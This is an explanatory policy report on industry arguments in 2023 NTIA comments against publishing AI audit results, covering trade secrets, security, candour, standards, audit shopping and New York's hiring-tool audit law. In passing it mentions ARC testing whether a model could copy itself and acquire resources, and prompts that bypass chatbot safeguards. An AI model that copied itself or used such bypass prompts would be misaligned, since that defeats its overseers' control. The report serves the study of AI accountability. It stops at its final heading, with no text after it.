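# Tech companies' and trade groups' arguments against publishing AI audit results in their 2023 comments to the NTIA

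## What the NTIA asked in April 2023 and who answered

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how outsiders could come to trust AI systems, and in particular how companies should have those systems audited and report the results. Technology companies and trade associations were among those who replied by the June deadline. Some of them argued that audit results should stay confidential or go only to regulators and vetted auditors, while others in the industry wanted more disclosure.

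The NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy and cannot order a company to commission or publish an audit. Unlike the Federal Communications Commission, it has "no real regulatory responsibilities", according to Brookings' *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration punches above its weight*. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, wrote in its comment that any report from the agency would have only persuasive value. It gave this as one more reason to concentrate on market-based measures, such as audits that companies offer voluntarily to win customers.

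So commenters were trying to persuade an adviser, and they had no draft rule to respond to. Companies that objected to publication in June 2023 did so before anyone had written down the requirement's scope and exceptions, which accounts for some of the vagueness in their arguments.

In January 2023, three months before the NTIA's request, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, issued its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process for managing the risks of AI systems. When the NTIA asked for comments, New York City had already passed a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. During the comment period, the White House persuaded leading developers to let thousands of outsiders test their models at the hacker conference DEF CON, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules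 for AI.

It was also already common for developers to publish documents about their own systems, though each company chose what to leave out. Meta introduced the "system card" in February 2022 as an account of how a whole AI system, often several models working together, performs a task. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which the NTIA eventually drew from the comments, compared several such documents. Meta's card for its LLaMA language model broke down the training data by source, including the 4.5% that came from the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which came with a system card on the model's risks, omitted the model's size, its hardware and the construction of its dataset.

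### The questions

The NTIA released its request on 11 April and published it two days later in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2023). The request contained 34 questions about "AI assurance", meaning reliable evidence for outsiders that an AI system is legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. The agency's head, Alan Davidson, launched it with a speech, *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability* (2023), that took financial auditing as the model. Davidson argued that audits create trust in a company's accounts, and that it took policy to make this happen in finance.

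The NTIA did not ask outright in any of its 34 questions whether audit results should be public. In the background section, it noted only that audits "may be made public or given limited circulation", for example to regulators. Commenters gave their views on publication while addressing other topics, mainly those in six of the questions.

Question 23 came closest to addressing the publication of audit results. The NTIA asked how auditors and companies should communicate accountability "products", such as audit results, to different stakeholders, whether reports should follow a standard form, and who should translate the results for the people an AI system affects. The agency assumed that someone outside the company would learn something, but did not specify who or how much.

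In questions 21, 24 and 27 the NTIA approached the subject from the auditor's side:

- Question 21 concerned the obstacles that keep information from outside examiners, and the policies that might ease their access.
- Question 24 concerned the main barriers to accountability in the private sector, including barriers to independent audits, with or without the company's cooperation.
- Question 27 concerned legal entitlements. The NTIA wanted to know whether nondisclosure agreements or trade secret protections impede audits and, if so, what changes in law or policy would help. (A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.)

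All three questions cast secrecy as a possible obstacle. A company that thought its secrecy legitimate had to answer somewhat against the grain.

Such a company could object more easily under Question 7, where the NTIA asked whether some accountability measures might frustrate the development of trustworthy AI or unduly burden innovation and the competitiveness of US developers. The company could argue there that publication backfires, for instance by making companies less candid in their own reviews.

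In Question 29, the NTIA asked how the lack of measurable benchmarks affects the uptake of audits. It contrasted financial auditing, where practices are fairly uniform, with the auditing of companies' environmental and social records, where standards differ widely, and it expected AI auditing to be a patchwork at least in the near term. It also passed on a warning that an audit with too narrow a scope can create a "false sense" of assurance. If standards are immature, readers may misread a published result, which is a reason to withhold it, but they also have more need to see the method because they can't rely on an accepted standard.

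The request's design limits what can be inferred from the answers. Commenters could skip questions, and the NTIA did not ask directly about publishing audit results, so a comment that doesn't mention publication does not show support or opposition. The NTIA also warned that it would generally post comments unchanged and told commenters to leave out proprietary information, so a company that had lost a trade secret through an audit report could hardly describe the secret in its comment.

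### Audits, assessments, evaluations and red teaming

The NTIA acknowledged in its request for comment that people in the field used "audit" and "assessment" in different ways, without standard definitions. Readers need definitions of four terms to follow the arguments.

An **audit** is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. In a third-party audit, an outside body conducts the examination. In the Federal Register, the NTIA cited an audit by Christo Wilson and colleagues of a candidate-screening tool made by pymetrics. They checked the claim that the tool satisfied the "four-fifths rule" of US employment law, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. For example, if a tool passes 50% of the men who apply, it should pass at least 40% of the women.

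An **impact assessment** is a company's own written review of an AI system's risks and the steps it has taken to reduce them. For example, a lender about to adopt a credit-scoring model might write down which applicants the model could wrongly refuse and how staff will catch the errors.

An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a developer might give a chatbot several hundred exam questions and count the right answers.

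**Red teaming** means trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. For example, testers might try to get a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb.

The categories overlap, and usage shifted even within the NTIA. In 2023 the agency spoke of both internal and external audits, whereas Goodman reserves "audit" for independent work and counts audits as one kind of evaluation. Differences in what each exercise produces matter more to the dispute over publication. A bias audit can produce a few ratios, while a red-team report can list attacks that worked. An objection to publishing the list may not apply to the ratios, and a commenter who writes "audit results" could mean either.

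### Degrees of disclosure

Audit results can also be published more or less openly. At least five arrangements were conceivable in 2023. The table lists them from most to least open, each with the closest precedent or proposal that the NTIA cited in its request.

| Arrangement | Who sees the findings | Nearest precedent or proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Anyone | The pymetrics audit, which appeared as a conference paper |
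| Summary or redacted version | Anyone, minus the parts removed | Model cards, short documents on a model's performance and limits |
| Filing with a regulator | The regulator, as a matter of course | A District of Columbia bill to send audits of certain algorithms to the attorney general |
| Release to a regulator on request | The regulator, if it asks | Federal Reserve guidance of 2011 on keeping model-testing records for independent examination |
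| Self-certification alone | Nobody outside the company | The annual data certifications that Connecticut requires of insurers |

The fit is inexact in places. The Federal Reserve wanted banks to have records that independent parties could examine, which is not quite the same as a procedure for requests. A conference paper may also leave out some of what the auditors saw.

Outsiders lose something at each step down the table. Readers of a summary depend on whoever decided what to leave out. When a company files its results with a regulator, officials judge them instead. The officials may be better equipped to do so, but a rejected job applicant learns nothing unless they act or release the findings. Filing is confidential disclosure only if the regulator isn't allowed to release what it receives. When a company releases results only on request, the regulator has to know enough to ask. With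 self-certification, outsiders learn that the company did an assessment but not what it found.

A company can also combine arrangements, for example by filing the full report with a regulator and publishing a summary. Someone who opposes full publication may therefore support any of several quite different alternatives.

### Access and publication

Commenters often conflated two objections that need separate answers. One is that an auditor with access to the system will see the company's secrets, and the other is that publishing the auditor's findings will reveal them.

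The NTIA distinguished "black box" audits, which outsiders conduct without the company's help, from "white box" audits, in which the company gives auditors substantial access to its models and processes. Goodman adds that the access required also depends on the question. Checking a tool for unlawful discrimination may require only its inputs and outputs, while assessing how criminals could misuse a large language model may require far more.

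How much of an AI system someone can examine does not determine how much they can publish about it. A researcher can test a hiring tool with matched pairs of fictitious applicants and publish every result without seeing the code, while an auditor under a nondisclosure agreement may read all of the code and publish a single sentence. Financial auditing, which the NTIA chose as its comparison, relies on this separation. Auditors examine a company's confidential books, and investors read the accounts and the auditor's opinion on them but not the ledgers.

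The remedies also differ. Goodman lists harm to trade secrets, and to the controls that prevent misuse, among the risks of giving outsiders access. The suggested safeguards are to vet researchers, monitor and limit what they can reach, and route them through an application programming interface, a controlled channel for querying a system from outside. These safeguards don't help once a list of weaknesses is public. To prevent that harm, the company needs to redact the list, delay publishing it until the flaws are fixed, or limit who can read it. Goodman discusses this danger separately, saying that a public registry of audit reports would have to balance transparency against exposing vulnerabilities to malign actors.

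If giving auditors access is too dangerous, white-box audits can't take place, so they produce no results to publish. But if the danger comes only from publication, the audits can go ahead, and the dispute is over who reads the results. Even if a commenter shows that an auditor would see trade secrets, a two-page summary of the audit might not contain any.

### Who answered

The comment period closed on 12 June, and four days later the NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments. Goodman later counted about 1,250 from individuals writing for themselves, about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity, and a few from elected and other officials. Industry, including trade associations, supplied approximately 48% of the institutional comments, nonprofit advocacy groups 37%, and academic and other research organisations 15%. Those shares work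 out to about 84, 65 and 26 comments respectively.

Most of the individuals wrote about other issues. According to Goodman, about 47% of the individuals were alarmed that AI developers were training models on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. The AI company Imbue analyzed about 1,200 of the individual comments by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about them, and had compared the model's answers with human ones. Imbue's *The need for trust* reports that 21% of these commenters described themselves as artists, compared with 1.6% of the US workforce, and that three quarters called for regulation of AI. The commenters were self-selected, as Imbue acknowledged, and tended to say more about harms than about solutions.

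The detailed argument over who should see audit results is therefore probably in the 175 or so institutional comments. Industry submitted just under half of these, more than any other group. The percentages count submissions and do not measure opinion, since a trade association may write for hundreds of companies and a start-up only for itself, and the companies disagreed with one another about disclosure.

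## The June 2023 comments on trade secrets and security

The *AI Accountability Policy Comment* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, argues in detail for keeping some audit information confidential. In response to the NTIA's question about accountability measures that backfire, it warns that disclosures, audits and assessments can expose trade secrets, other intellectual property and private data, especially when third parties carry them out. It says this exposure could speed up races between AI developers or "adversarial states", and could show attackers a system's weaknesses or a way to reach sensitive data.

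The company did not explain how a leak would speed up a race. Presumably a developer that learns how a rival trained a better model can catch up sooner, and the rival then feels pressure to release its next model with less testing. If so, the harm depends on disclosing something a competitor can copy, such as a training method. An attacker wants different information, such as a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, and an audit report could contain both kinds or neither.

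### What auditors may see

Most of the detail in Anthropic's comment is about giving auditors access to models rather than publishing what they find. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic says the weights may represent tens of millions of dollars or more of computing, and that a developer can't keep them secure if outside companies regularly have access to them.

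Anthropic nevertheless thought ordinary customer access was not enough for an audit. Models can often perform new tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. An auditor who only puts questions to the finished product may therefore miss abilities that a criminal could bring out by fine-tuning it. Anthropic proposed a fine-tuning interface that would let auditors train and test a version of the model without access to its weights. It was building one for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that had been working with it since November 2022 to test whether Anthropic's model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own.

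In a passage that Goodman quotes, ARC told the NTIA that auditors must be able to simulate the access a malign actor would have after stealing a model's architecture and parameters. A fine-tuning interface partly meets this standard, since a thief would probably fine-tune the model too, but it doesn't let the auditor examine the model's internals. Anthropic conceded that future evaluations, particularly of how a model works internally, may require access to the weights. It suggested that auditors and companies could reduce the risk by temporarily exchanging staff.

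It also proposed that audits require only the minimum information needed to verify a property of the system, and that only "highly-vetted" auditors with expertise in both machine learning and information security get detailed access.

Finally, Anthropic proposed a confidential government registry of large training runs. Developers would register a run before starting it if it needed at least about 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The entry might include the model's size and type, the computing power, the expected completion date, the safety plan and the procedures for halting the run. The law would bar public disclosure of these details, although a developer's commitment to register could be public. The proposal does not bear directly on audit results, because a registry entry describes a model that doesn't exist yet. A rival could learn a good deal from an entry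 that wouldn't be in a test report on a released product.

### Disclosure without publication

Anthropic asked for a legal requirement that companies deploying AI systems disclose their evaluation methods and results, so that researchers and policymakers could see where existing tests fall short. But it said the disclosures "need not be made public" if publication would compromise intellectual property or confidential information.

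That exception could be narrow or very wide. "Confidential information" is broader than trade secrets and can mean anything a company chooses not to release. The company also did not say who would decide whether publication would compromise such information. If developers could decide this themselves, without having to persuade a regulator, the duty to publish would be close to voluntary.

Elsewhere in the comment, Anthropic wrote that information such as whether a model passed an evaluation "could potentially be shared more widely" without compromising the model. To protect trade secrets, the company suggested either self-certification or "clean room" audits, in which auditors sign a nondisclosure agreement, have no direct contact with the system's developers, and publish only high-level findings. The public would learn more from a clean-room audit, because the auditor could report in its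 own words that the model failed.

Clean-room audits may also be less thorough, though more independent, if auditors can't talk to laboratory staff. Anthropic also told the NTIA that auditors still relied heavily on these staff, who know best how to draw out a model's hidden abilities.

The company also promised model cards for all its future releases. It recommended guidelines for publishing models' performance in evaluations and red teaming, and suggested that carefully designed liability rules might penalise companies that fail to look for risks and disclose them. Its objection to publication therefore applies mainly to technical detail.

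### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) makes no case against publication. The company called system cards "a key part of our approach to accountability" and said it had published two, for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. It thought outsiders could reasonably expect information about a system's impacts and about safeguards such as access controls and monitoring for abuse. It also said the cards are valuable partly because their examples give readers a more concrete idea of a system's risks and the steps taken to reduce them.

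OpenAI discussed how to choose independent assessors and what standards they should apply, but not who should read their reports. It raised the security of disclosed information only when discussing the registration of training runs, where it called security "crucial". That concern resembles Anthropic's about the registry Anthropic proposed, and is not an argument for confidential audits.

Google acknowledged a trade-off between transparency and security in its comment, which Goodman cites under the name of its laboratory, Google DeepMind. It proposed varying the detail by audience. A general disclosure would outline a system's logic, name the inputs that most influence its outputs, and mention inputs a reader might have expected but the developer left out, such as gender or race. Expert users and reviewers, including regulators, would get more technical information on performance "where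 appropriate".

Microsoft recommended a public registry of high-risk AI systems and described the "transparency notes" it publishes for its AI services, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*. In a May 2023 policy paper that Goodman quotes, Microsoft also said that transparency reports would be helpful if the whole industry adopted them. But a registry entry or a transparency note can omit audit findings, so neither shows what Microsoft thought about publishing them.

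Google and Microsoft may have discussed confidentiality in parts of their comments that these excerpts and summaries omit. The comment from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, was not read for this report, so no conclusion can be drawn about its position.

### The trade associations

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, was more willing to treat records as proprietary. It listed data sources, an algorithm's relative weights, changes to the model and "output results" among the records that companies using generative AI might keep for internal review. It said much of this would probably be proprietary and excluded from reporting requirements. The list includes both things a competitor could copy and results that may show only how a system behaved, and the Chamber did not say which of these it considered proprietary.

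The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted industry to discuss with researchers what information third parties should not receive. But in answering the NTIA's question about communicating audit results, it asked for flexible reporting suited to each sector and did not raise confidentiality. It even proposed an "AI Service Card" that the average person could understand, covering the type of data, the system's purpose and the company's internal safeguards, though not necessarily whether those safeguards worked.

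The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2023), which represents more than 450 companies, supported documentation, risk assessments and transparency measures "where appropriate", as long as they protected trade secrets. For high-risk systems, it wanted the agencies responsible for each sector to balance transparency against trade secrets, privacy and security. It also endorsed a definition of accountability agreed by the United States and the European Union, which includes a duty to disclose results "in a transparent manner". The definition doesn't specify who must receive the results, so SIIA could endorse it and still prefer that some go only to a regulator.

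Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, was more explicit about who should receive disclosures. In its comment, quoted by Goodman, it said the government should consider disclosures to regulators and to developers who build on a model, but "not the general public". Credo AI's stated purpose was to ensure that models are fit for use, which applies even when no secret is at stake.

### Which findings are trade secrets

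The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must derive independent economic value from not being generally known to, or "readily ascertainable through proper means" by, someone else who could profit from it. Marking a document "confidential" therefore doesn't by itself make its contents a trade secret.

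The table applies that test to each part of an audit report and separately indicates whether that part would help an attacker. The entries are interpretations of the statute's wording, not court rulings on audits.

| Part of the report | Likely to be a trade secret? | Useful to an attacker? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Yes, unless the developer has released them | Yes |
| Sources and mix of training data | Often, if the developer has kept them private | Sometimes |
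| Details of successful attacks | Uncertain | Yes, at least until the developer fixes the flaw |
| Test scores | Rarely for a released model, more plausibly before release | Seldom |
| Pass or fail | Very rarely | Seldom |

Model weights most easily meet the definition of a trade secret, but they don't belong in an audit report. An auditor may need them to run a test, but the report can explain the result without them. The risk of a leak or theft comes from access to the weights, so withholding the report doesn't reduce it.

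Training data is a closer case because, although text from public websites isn't secret, the selection and proportions may be valuable to a rival. Meta published a breakdown by source for its first LLaMA model, but its card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a "new mix" of publicly available data, as Goodman notes. Meta may have wanted to protect a secret or to avoid questions about copyright, and readers can't tell which from the card. An auditor could usually report that the data under-represents some group without disclosing the full mix.

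Security is a better reason than trade secrecy for withholding the details of attacks on AI models. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards may be worth little to a competitor, and any customer might discover it by experimenting, so its status as a trade secret is doubtful. But it could be very useful to a criminal. This security concern is often temporary. Anthropic said that developers can use successful attacks to make later models harder to break. Once a developer has done so, publishing the attack is less risky, though some risk may remain if the same prompt works on other companies' models.

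Some defences, however, stop working no matter when they are published. Mastercard warned the NTIA that transparency shouldn't help malicious actors bypass AI-powered fraud prevention, in a comment that Goodman quotes. If a bank published the spending patterns that trigger a fraud alert, thieves could stay just below the threshold, and the bank couldn't fix the problem without changing the rule. The bank could still publish how often the system wrongly blocks customers, and whether it does so more often for some groups.

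Scores are harder to defend as secrets. If a model is on sale, anyone who can query it may be able to run a standard test and get about the same score, which makes the score readily ascertainable. The argument is stronger before release, because rivals could learn from a score how far ahead a developer is. A company might also argue that its terms of service forbid such testing, which would make it an improper means of getting the score. A poor score has some commercial value to a competitor, who could advertise it but couldn't use it to build a better model. Treating a score as a trade secret because it is embarrassing would protect the information that audits are meant to find.

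A pass or fail result reveals the least information, but a published fail on a test for help with weapons would let criminals know which model to look for. Under Anthropic's proposals, though, a developer whose model exceeded a risk threshold without adequate safeguards would have to notify regulators and halt deployment, so criminals could not buy access to the model.

The race argument is similarly limited. Developers already publish favourable scores voluntarily, which suggests they don't consider scores in general dangerous to share with rivals. Anthropic's concern is much more convincing for training methods and weights. Anthropic didn't cite a leaked audit report either, although a company had reason not to describe its losses in a public docket.

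### Replies to the secrecy argument

A public interest may outweigh even a genuine trade secret. The nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, or KEI (2023), argued that policymakers should require transparent source code and algorithms in some areas, for instance to protect people from harmful or misleading programs. It criticized US trade agreements that restrict such requirements. The agreement with Mexico and Canada bars each country from demanding access to the source code of the others' companies, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of importing or selling the software.

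KEI defended access to code and made no argument about audit results. A bias ratio is neither source code nor an algorithm, so the clause KEI attacked would not obviously stop a government from requiring publication of one. Under the treaty text, a regulator can obtain code for a specific investigation, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. According to a footnote, this does not harm the code's status as a trade secret. Companies can therefore keep their legal protection when they give material to a regulator on those terms. This makes confidential filing a workable alternative to publication and weakens any claim that trade secrets justify telling regulators nothing.

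The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Policy for AI* (2023) replies more directly. The group's members, who came from several sectors and signed in a personal capacity, accepted that privacy, intellectual property and the spread of dangerous models matter. But they said the government "cannot allow them to continue to be hurdles" to meaningful access. They proposed controlled interfaces, with special credentials for auditors who examine more sensitive risks, and asked the government to scrutinise the "no audit" clauses common in AI companies' terms of use.

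This is close to Anthropic's position on access but further from it on results. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted evaluation results to reach a range of stakeholders, "including the public", and suggested a central registry of audit reports that anyone could consult on request. It conceded that any scheme for qualified researchers would have to deal with trade secrets, because a researcher employed by a competitor might have commercial as well as safety motives for probing a system. That is a strong reason to check who the auditors are but a weaker one to withhold their conclusions, since the competitor's researcher would learn far more from examining the system than from reading a published summary.

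Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Before the National Telecommunication and Information* that accountability need not compromise trade secrets. The group, computer scientists and lawyers at Boston University and the University of Chicago, pointed to contracts that bind outside researchers and to cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove to an outsider that a statement about its software is true without revealing the software.

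The cryptographic technique works only for properties that someone can define exactly. It is promising for bias audits, where a developer might prove that a hiring model satisfies the four-fifths rule on a fixed set of applicants. It currently helps little with red teaming, because "this chatbot will not help a terrorist" has no comparable definition. Testers still have to try attacks, and someone still has to decide how much of the list to publish.

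Canetti and colleagues also said that companies have often used claims of privacy or intellectual property as a pretext for avoiding scrutiny. They cite a law review article on privacy pretexts by Rory Van Loo, one of the group, which is thin support for that accusation. Their proposal doesn't depend on it, though. They accepted that real conflicts might exist, but wanted any company that asserts one to substantiate it and show that no workaround is viable. Under that rule, a developer using Anthropic's exception for confidential information would have to identify the passage that reveals a secret and explain why removing it, or publishing only the score, would not be enough.

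## The June 2023 comments on candour, gaming and immature standards

In its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argued that companies look less hard for problems when they expect outsiders to read what they find. BSA's members include Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Workday. Its comments contain the fullest version of this objection, which could apply even to an audit report with no secrets.

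BSA asked for a federal law requiring both developers (the companies that build AI systems) and deployers (the companies that use them) to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses, before launch and every year afterwards. But it opposed mandatory third-party audits, and it wanted companies to keep the assessments confidential.

### The candour argument

BSA thought an impact assessment was valuable mainly because it changes how a company works. Staff from across the company examine a system's purpose, data, design and test results, and fix the problems they find. Public disclosure, BSA wrote, would "result in less thorough examinations that do not surface as many issues". It added, more tentatively, that sending assessments or audits to a regulator unprompted could have the same effect.

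BSA didn't describe how this would happen, but suppose an employee at a bank suspects that a credit model turns down too many older applicants. She can write this down in an internal document and ask for a test. But if a plaintiff's lawyer will read the document, the bank's own lawyers may prefer that nobody raise the question, because a company that recorded a risk and did little about it looks worse in court than one that never noticed it.

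As an alternative, BSA proposed that companies certify themselves and give their assessments only to regulators who asked for them during an investigation. People within the company who hadn't worked on the system would review the testing, and senior managers would be told about the risks.

BSA offered no study or example to show that publication makes assessments worse. Its proposal would still let regulators have the record during an investigation, when a frank record is most dangerous to a company, so staff who worry about hostile readers would still have a reason to be guarded. BSA presumably thought that a small chance of an investigation discourages candour less than certain disclosure does. That is plausible, but a small chance of being found out also gives a careless company little reason to do the assessment properly.

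Self-certification doesn't help outsiders tell a company that spent an afternoon on its assessment from one that spent three months, because both could issue the same certificate. BSA nevertheless said it would assure outsiders "that risks have been identified and addressed".

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, worried about this kind of box-ticking. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) cited legal scholar Ari Waldman's argument that vague privacy rules let companies set up risk assessments that protect them from liability without protecting consumers. EPIC wanted independent investigations, yearly audits and plain-language summaries, and it quoted the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for public results "whenever possible". It also warned that quality certificates could persuade consumers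 that a system was risk-free.

EPIC described the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which would avoid part of the conflict. Companies would send summaries of their impact assessments to the Federal Trade Commission, which would publish parts of those summaries. The full assessments would stay private, so staff could write frankly in them. BSA would probably still have objected, because companies would have to send the summaries without the regulator asking for them. EPIC also noted that Canada already required its government to publish its own algorithmic impact assessments. Comparing those with confidential assessments would be a reasonable test of BSA's prediction, though officials don't face the same commercial pressures as companies.

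Two other commenters thought outside readers could improve a company's internal work. OpenAI wrote that preparing its published system cards "helps shape our internal practices". The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the auditors of US public companies, said managers have to build better controls and records when an independent auditor will check what they report. It pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which companies assess their financial controls every year and outside auditors attest to the assessment, and cited research linking effective controls to better financial information. Its members would profit from a similar rule for AI, but the evidence is still relevant because it concerns companies that knew outsiders would read the results.

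The candour argument is also stronger for impact assessments than for bias audits, though BSA applied it to both. Much of an impact assessment depends on what employees are willing to suggest might go wrong. In a bias audit, the law can prescribe the calculation, so reluctant staff have less room to make it uninformative, although they may still choose the data.

### The lack of standards

BSA also told the NTIA that AI auditing was too immature for mandatory third-party audits. The International Organization for Standardization had issued some AI standards, but several others were unfinished. No professional body governed AI auditors or enforced ethical rules for them. Companies had no established way to pick a competent auditor or decide what the auditor should measure. BSA contrasted this with cybersecurity, where customers routinely ask suppliers for certificates showing that they meet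 known standards.

TechNet (2023), a network of technology companies, called mandatory audits premature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had "strong apprehensions" about them and wanted more research, standardisation and practitioners before any were required. It said audits and assessments can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a start-up may be unable to afford, and hoped industry standards would reduce the cost.

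Business Roundtable (2023), an association of chief executives, said some features of responsible AI may never suit technical standards, because the systems change so quickly and have so many uses. It added that technology-specific standards can soon become outdated. Under BSA's argument, auditing could become compulsory once the standards bodies had finished, but Business Roundtable's objection may still apply after that.

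OpenAI also thought the choice of assessors and standards was unsettled, but Anthropic gave the most detail about the tests themselves. It said that outsiders assumed evaluation was more mature than it was, that many ready-made tests had no scientific validation and needed extra work to run, and that red teaming wasn't standardised. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, took eight researchers about 2.5 person-years to build, but there was still no working public version, so each developer had to write its own. A common test for toxic language relied on a classifier that sometimes flagged non-toxic African American Vernacular English as toxic.

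Anthropic's account supports BSA's premise, but Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It saw the weakness of the tests as a reason for companies to disclose their methods and results, subject to its confidentiality exception.

Poor standards are a good reason not to force every company to buy an audit of uncertain quality, but a weaker reason to withhold an audit that has already been done, since the auditor can explain the method. The Center for Audit Quality agreed with BSA that an auditor without suitable criteria may be unable to do the work. It asked for safety standards, independent assurance and a consistent report format that states the criteria, the level of assurance and any limitations.

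Secrecy may also delay the standards. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how undisclosed audit reports hinder public knowledge about auditing standards. If companies can wait for standards before publishing, auditors can't learn from one another's work in the meantime, and both the standards and publication could take a long time.

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy took a similar view. Their comment proposed a standards body modelled on those for financial and sustainability reporting, but also called for many kinds of assessment in the meantime, by people with different levels of access (Princeton CITP, 2023). Outsiders might notice problems that a company's chosen auditors had missed.

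### Three ways to game an audit

BSA warned that without common standards, companies can select auditors with "the most favorable criteria, methods, and scope". Suppose four auditors use different methods and each would independently pass a certain hiring tool with probability 0.3. The chance that all four fail it is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the chance that at least one passes it is about 0.76. A vendor that can try all four and show customers only the best report will therefore usually have a passing report to show, even though each auditor is more likely to fail the tool than pass it.

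This is a good argument for shared standards. If the auditors used the same criteria and data, they would mostly agree, and trying four would help the vendor little more than trying one. If better standards also cut each auditor's chance of passing the tool to 0.1, the vendor's chance of getting at least one pass would fall to about 0.34, even if the four still judged independently.

It is a poor argument for secrecy. A reader who can see the auditor's methods may notice that they were lenient, which a customer can't do from a certificate alone. Publishing only the final report would still hide the three failed audits, so companies would also have to register each audit before it began, or publish all of them. In the example, the chance that all four auditors pass the tool is below 1%.

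BSA preferred internal impact assessments partly because of this problem. But a company that does its own assessment chooses the assessor, the criteria and the scope.

An accurate audit can still lead to a misleading report. The company or its auditor may describe a narrow test as proof of fairness, or mention missing data only in a footnote. BSA feared something similar, but here the company has found the problem and plays it down. Publication encourages this by creating an audience to impress, but it also lets other people check the report. A required format would leave less room for flattering descriptions.

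A developer that knows the questions in a test can train its model on them, which raises the score without making the model better at anything else. BSA, the Chamber, OpenAI and Anthropic did not use this as an argument for confidentiality. Princeton CITP came closest, warning that data leakage, in which a model is trained and tested on the same data, had affected hundreds of papers. It added in a footnote that a generative model might do surprisingly well on a test because it had memorised leaked material. Its concern was mistakes rather than cheating, and it suggested more documentation through model information sheets.

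If commenters had argued that developers might train their models to the test, that would have justified withholding the test questions, but not the results. Examination boards, for example, keep next year's paper secret but still publish grades.

A bias audit is harder to memorise, since it usually measures how a tool treated real applicants. A vendor could still adjust the tool to reach a known threshold. New York City has required companies to post such audits since 2023. Its experience gives some indication of whether vendors have adjusted their tools in this way, and is a better test of BSA's other predictions.

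### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, a few weeks after the comment deadline. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

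The main result is the **impact ratio**, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer complies by posting the 0.75. It may still be at risk under federal discrimination law.

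BSA told the NTIA that other places should not copy the law. It objected to third-party audits and argued that posting the results could make a workforce less diverse, because applicants "may be discouraged to apply to companies with lower selection rates".

BSA gave no evidence for this, though it could be right. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which equal-opportunity and diversity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers, but those were general statements, not statistics about a hiring tool. The paper also points out that the law was meant to let applicants avoid biased tools. Some of the deterrence BSA feared would therefore be the law working as intended, and an employer could prevent it by using a fairer tool.

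Few applicants were likely to see the results. For the study, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report. Students who searched for audit reports clicked through an average of 19 pages.

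The other employers may still have been complying with the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city defined this to mean roughly that the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule the rest. Each employer decides whether its tool fits the definition. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which a missing report may mean that an employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is hiding a bad result. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's other employers.

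The reports that employers posted looked good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the students began their search. The researchers suggest that lawyers may consider a city fine less risky than giving plaintiffs evidence, a point that Consumer Reports' *New Research* highlighted in its account of the study.

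This is the best support for BSA's view that publication changes what companies do. But the clients in the interviews had still commissioned the audits. They avoided publishing the results, and BSA's proposal wouldn't have required them to publish. At least one employer stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York, a response BSA didn't predict.

### What the posted audits contained

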